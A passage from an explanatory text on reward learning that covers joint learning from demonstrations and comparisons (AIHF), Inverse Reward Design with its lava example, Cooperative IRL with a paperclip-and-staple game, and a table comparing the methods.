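where $\pi_r$ is the best policy for reward $r$ with a KL penalty, $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other one. The weights $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ set the influence of each kind of data. With $\gamma=0$, this is ordinary preference learning.

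The algorithm alternates between two updates. The reward update raises the scores of demonstrations relative to the model's own responses, and of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The policy update then trains the model on the new reward. The reward update treats every demonstration as better than the model's own response, which is reasonable at first but becomes less so as the model improves.

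One test measured how often reward models identified the better of two responses. The AIHF reward was right 72.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for a reward trained only on comparisons and 51.2% for DPO's implicit reward. Almost all of AIHF's advantage over the comparison-only reward came from reasoning questions, where its accuracy was 76.8% and the comparison-only reward's was 69.2%. AIHF also had more data, so the test shows that demonstrations can add something to comparisons, but not that joint training is better than using the two in sequence.

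### A written reward as evidence

Sometimes a programmer writes a reward with only certain situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats such a reward as evidence about the programmer's goal. In the paper's example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and the robot later encounters lava. The written reward has no sensible value for lava, so a robot that maximises it as written may drive into the lava.

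Their method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well where they test them. If $w$ is the true set of reward weights and $\tilde w$ the written one, then

$$P(\tilde w\mid w)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi\big)$$

where $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature totals of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in the test environment, and $\beta$ measures the designer's skill. Bayes' theorem turns this into a probability for each possible $w$. The exact calculation is expensive because it involves every reward the designer could have written. As an approximation, the robot can pretend that it received $\beta$ demonstrations with feature totals $\tilde\phi$, and run maximum-entropy IRL on them.

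Suppose that, before testing, the penalty for crossing lava is equally likely to be 0 or 10. The test environment contained no lava, so the odds stay the same. A shortcut across lava that saves 3 points is therefore worth 3 − 5 = −2 on average and 3 − 10 = −7 in the worse case, so the robot goes round. In simulations, this cautious planning did much better than taking the written reward literally, even when the robot had no lava detector. However, the robot may also avoid unfamiliar things that are harmless, such as a new carpet.

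### An expert who knows they are teaching

Ordinary IRL assumes that the expert acts as if nobody were learning from them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the person and the robot as players in a game where both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. A robot that learns someone wants coffee therefore fetches it for them rather than trying to get coffee for itself. The person also has a reason to teach the robot, because helping it learn the reward can increase what they both receive.

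In one example, a person values paperclips at $\theta$ each and staples at $1-\theta$. The person first makes two items of either kind, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The true $\theta$ is 0.49, but the robot initially considers all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. Someone acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer a preference for staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot infers that the two kinds are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

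This works even if the robot takes the demonstration literally, because only someone with $\theta=0.5$ would have any reason to make one of each when acting alone. The opposite mismatch is worse. If the robot expects a lesson but the person is just making two staples, the robot makes 90 more. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that in all games with a shared reward, a teacher paired with a literal robot does better than a person who isn't teaching paired with a robot that expects teaching. Taking people's behaviour literally may therefore be safer when it is unclear whether they are teaching.

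Finding the best pair of strategies takes a lot of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the game to a planning problem for a single agent, but that agent must track every combination of state and possible reward.

### Choosing a method

Behaviour cloning takes little enough work to try first. Recovering a reward is most likely to be worth the extra work when the goal is simpler than the behaviour and the learner can practise, or when conditions will change in ways the demonstrations help to predict. Asking people to compare results is more useful when they can recognise a good result but can't produce one.

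| Method | Data | Main assumption | Cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Demonstrations | The policy can represent the expert | One round of supervised training | Many demonstrations and stable conditions |
| IRL | Demonstrations, and usually a simulator | The model of how the expert chooses is right | Repeated policy training | Simple goals that require complicated behaviour |
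| Preference learning with a reward model | Comparisons | One reward explains everyone's choices | A reward model, then reinforcement learning | Results that are easier to judge than to produce |
| DPO | Comparisons | As above, and the comparisons cover the important responses | One round of supervised training | Limited computing power |
| Joint learning (AIHF) | Demonstrations and comparisons | The same reward explains both | Repeated reward and policy training | Two datasets that each leave gaps |
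| Inverse reward design | A written reward and its test environment | The reward worked well where the designer tested it | Planning under many possible rewards | Rewards that will meet new conditions |
| Cooperative IRL | Interaction with a person | The person and the machine anticipate each other correctly | Planning over states and possible rewards | People who can teach during the task |
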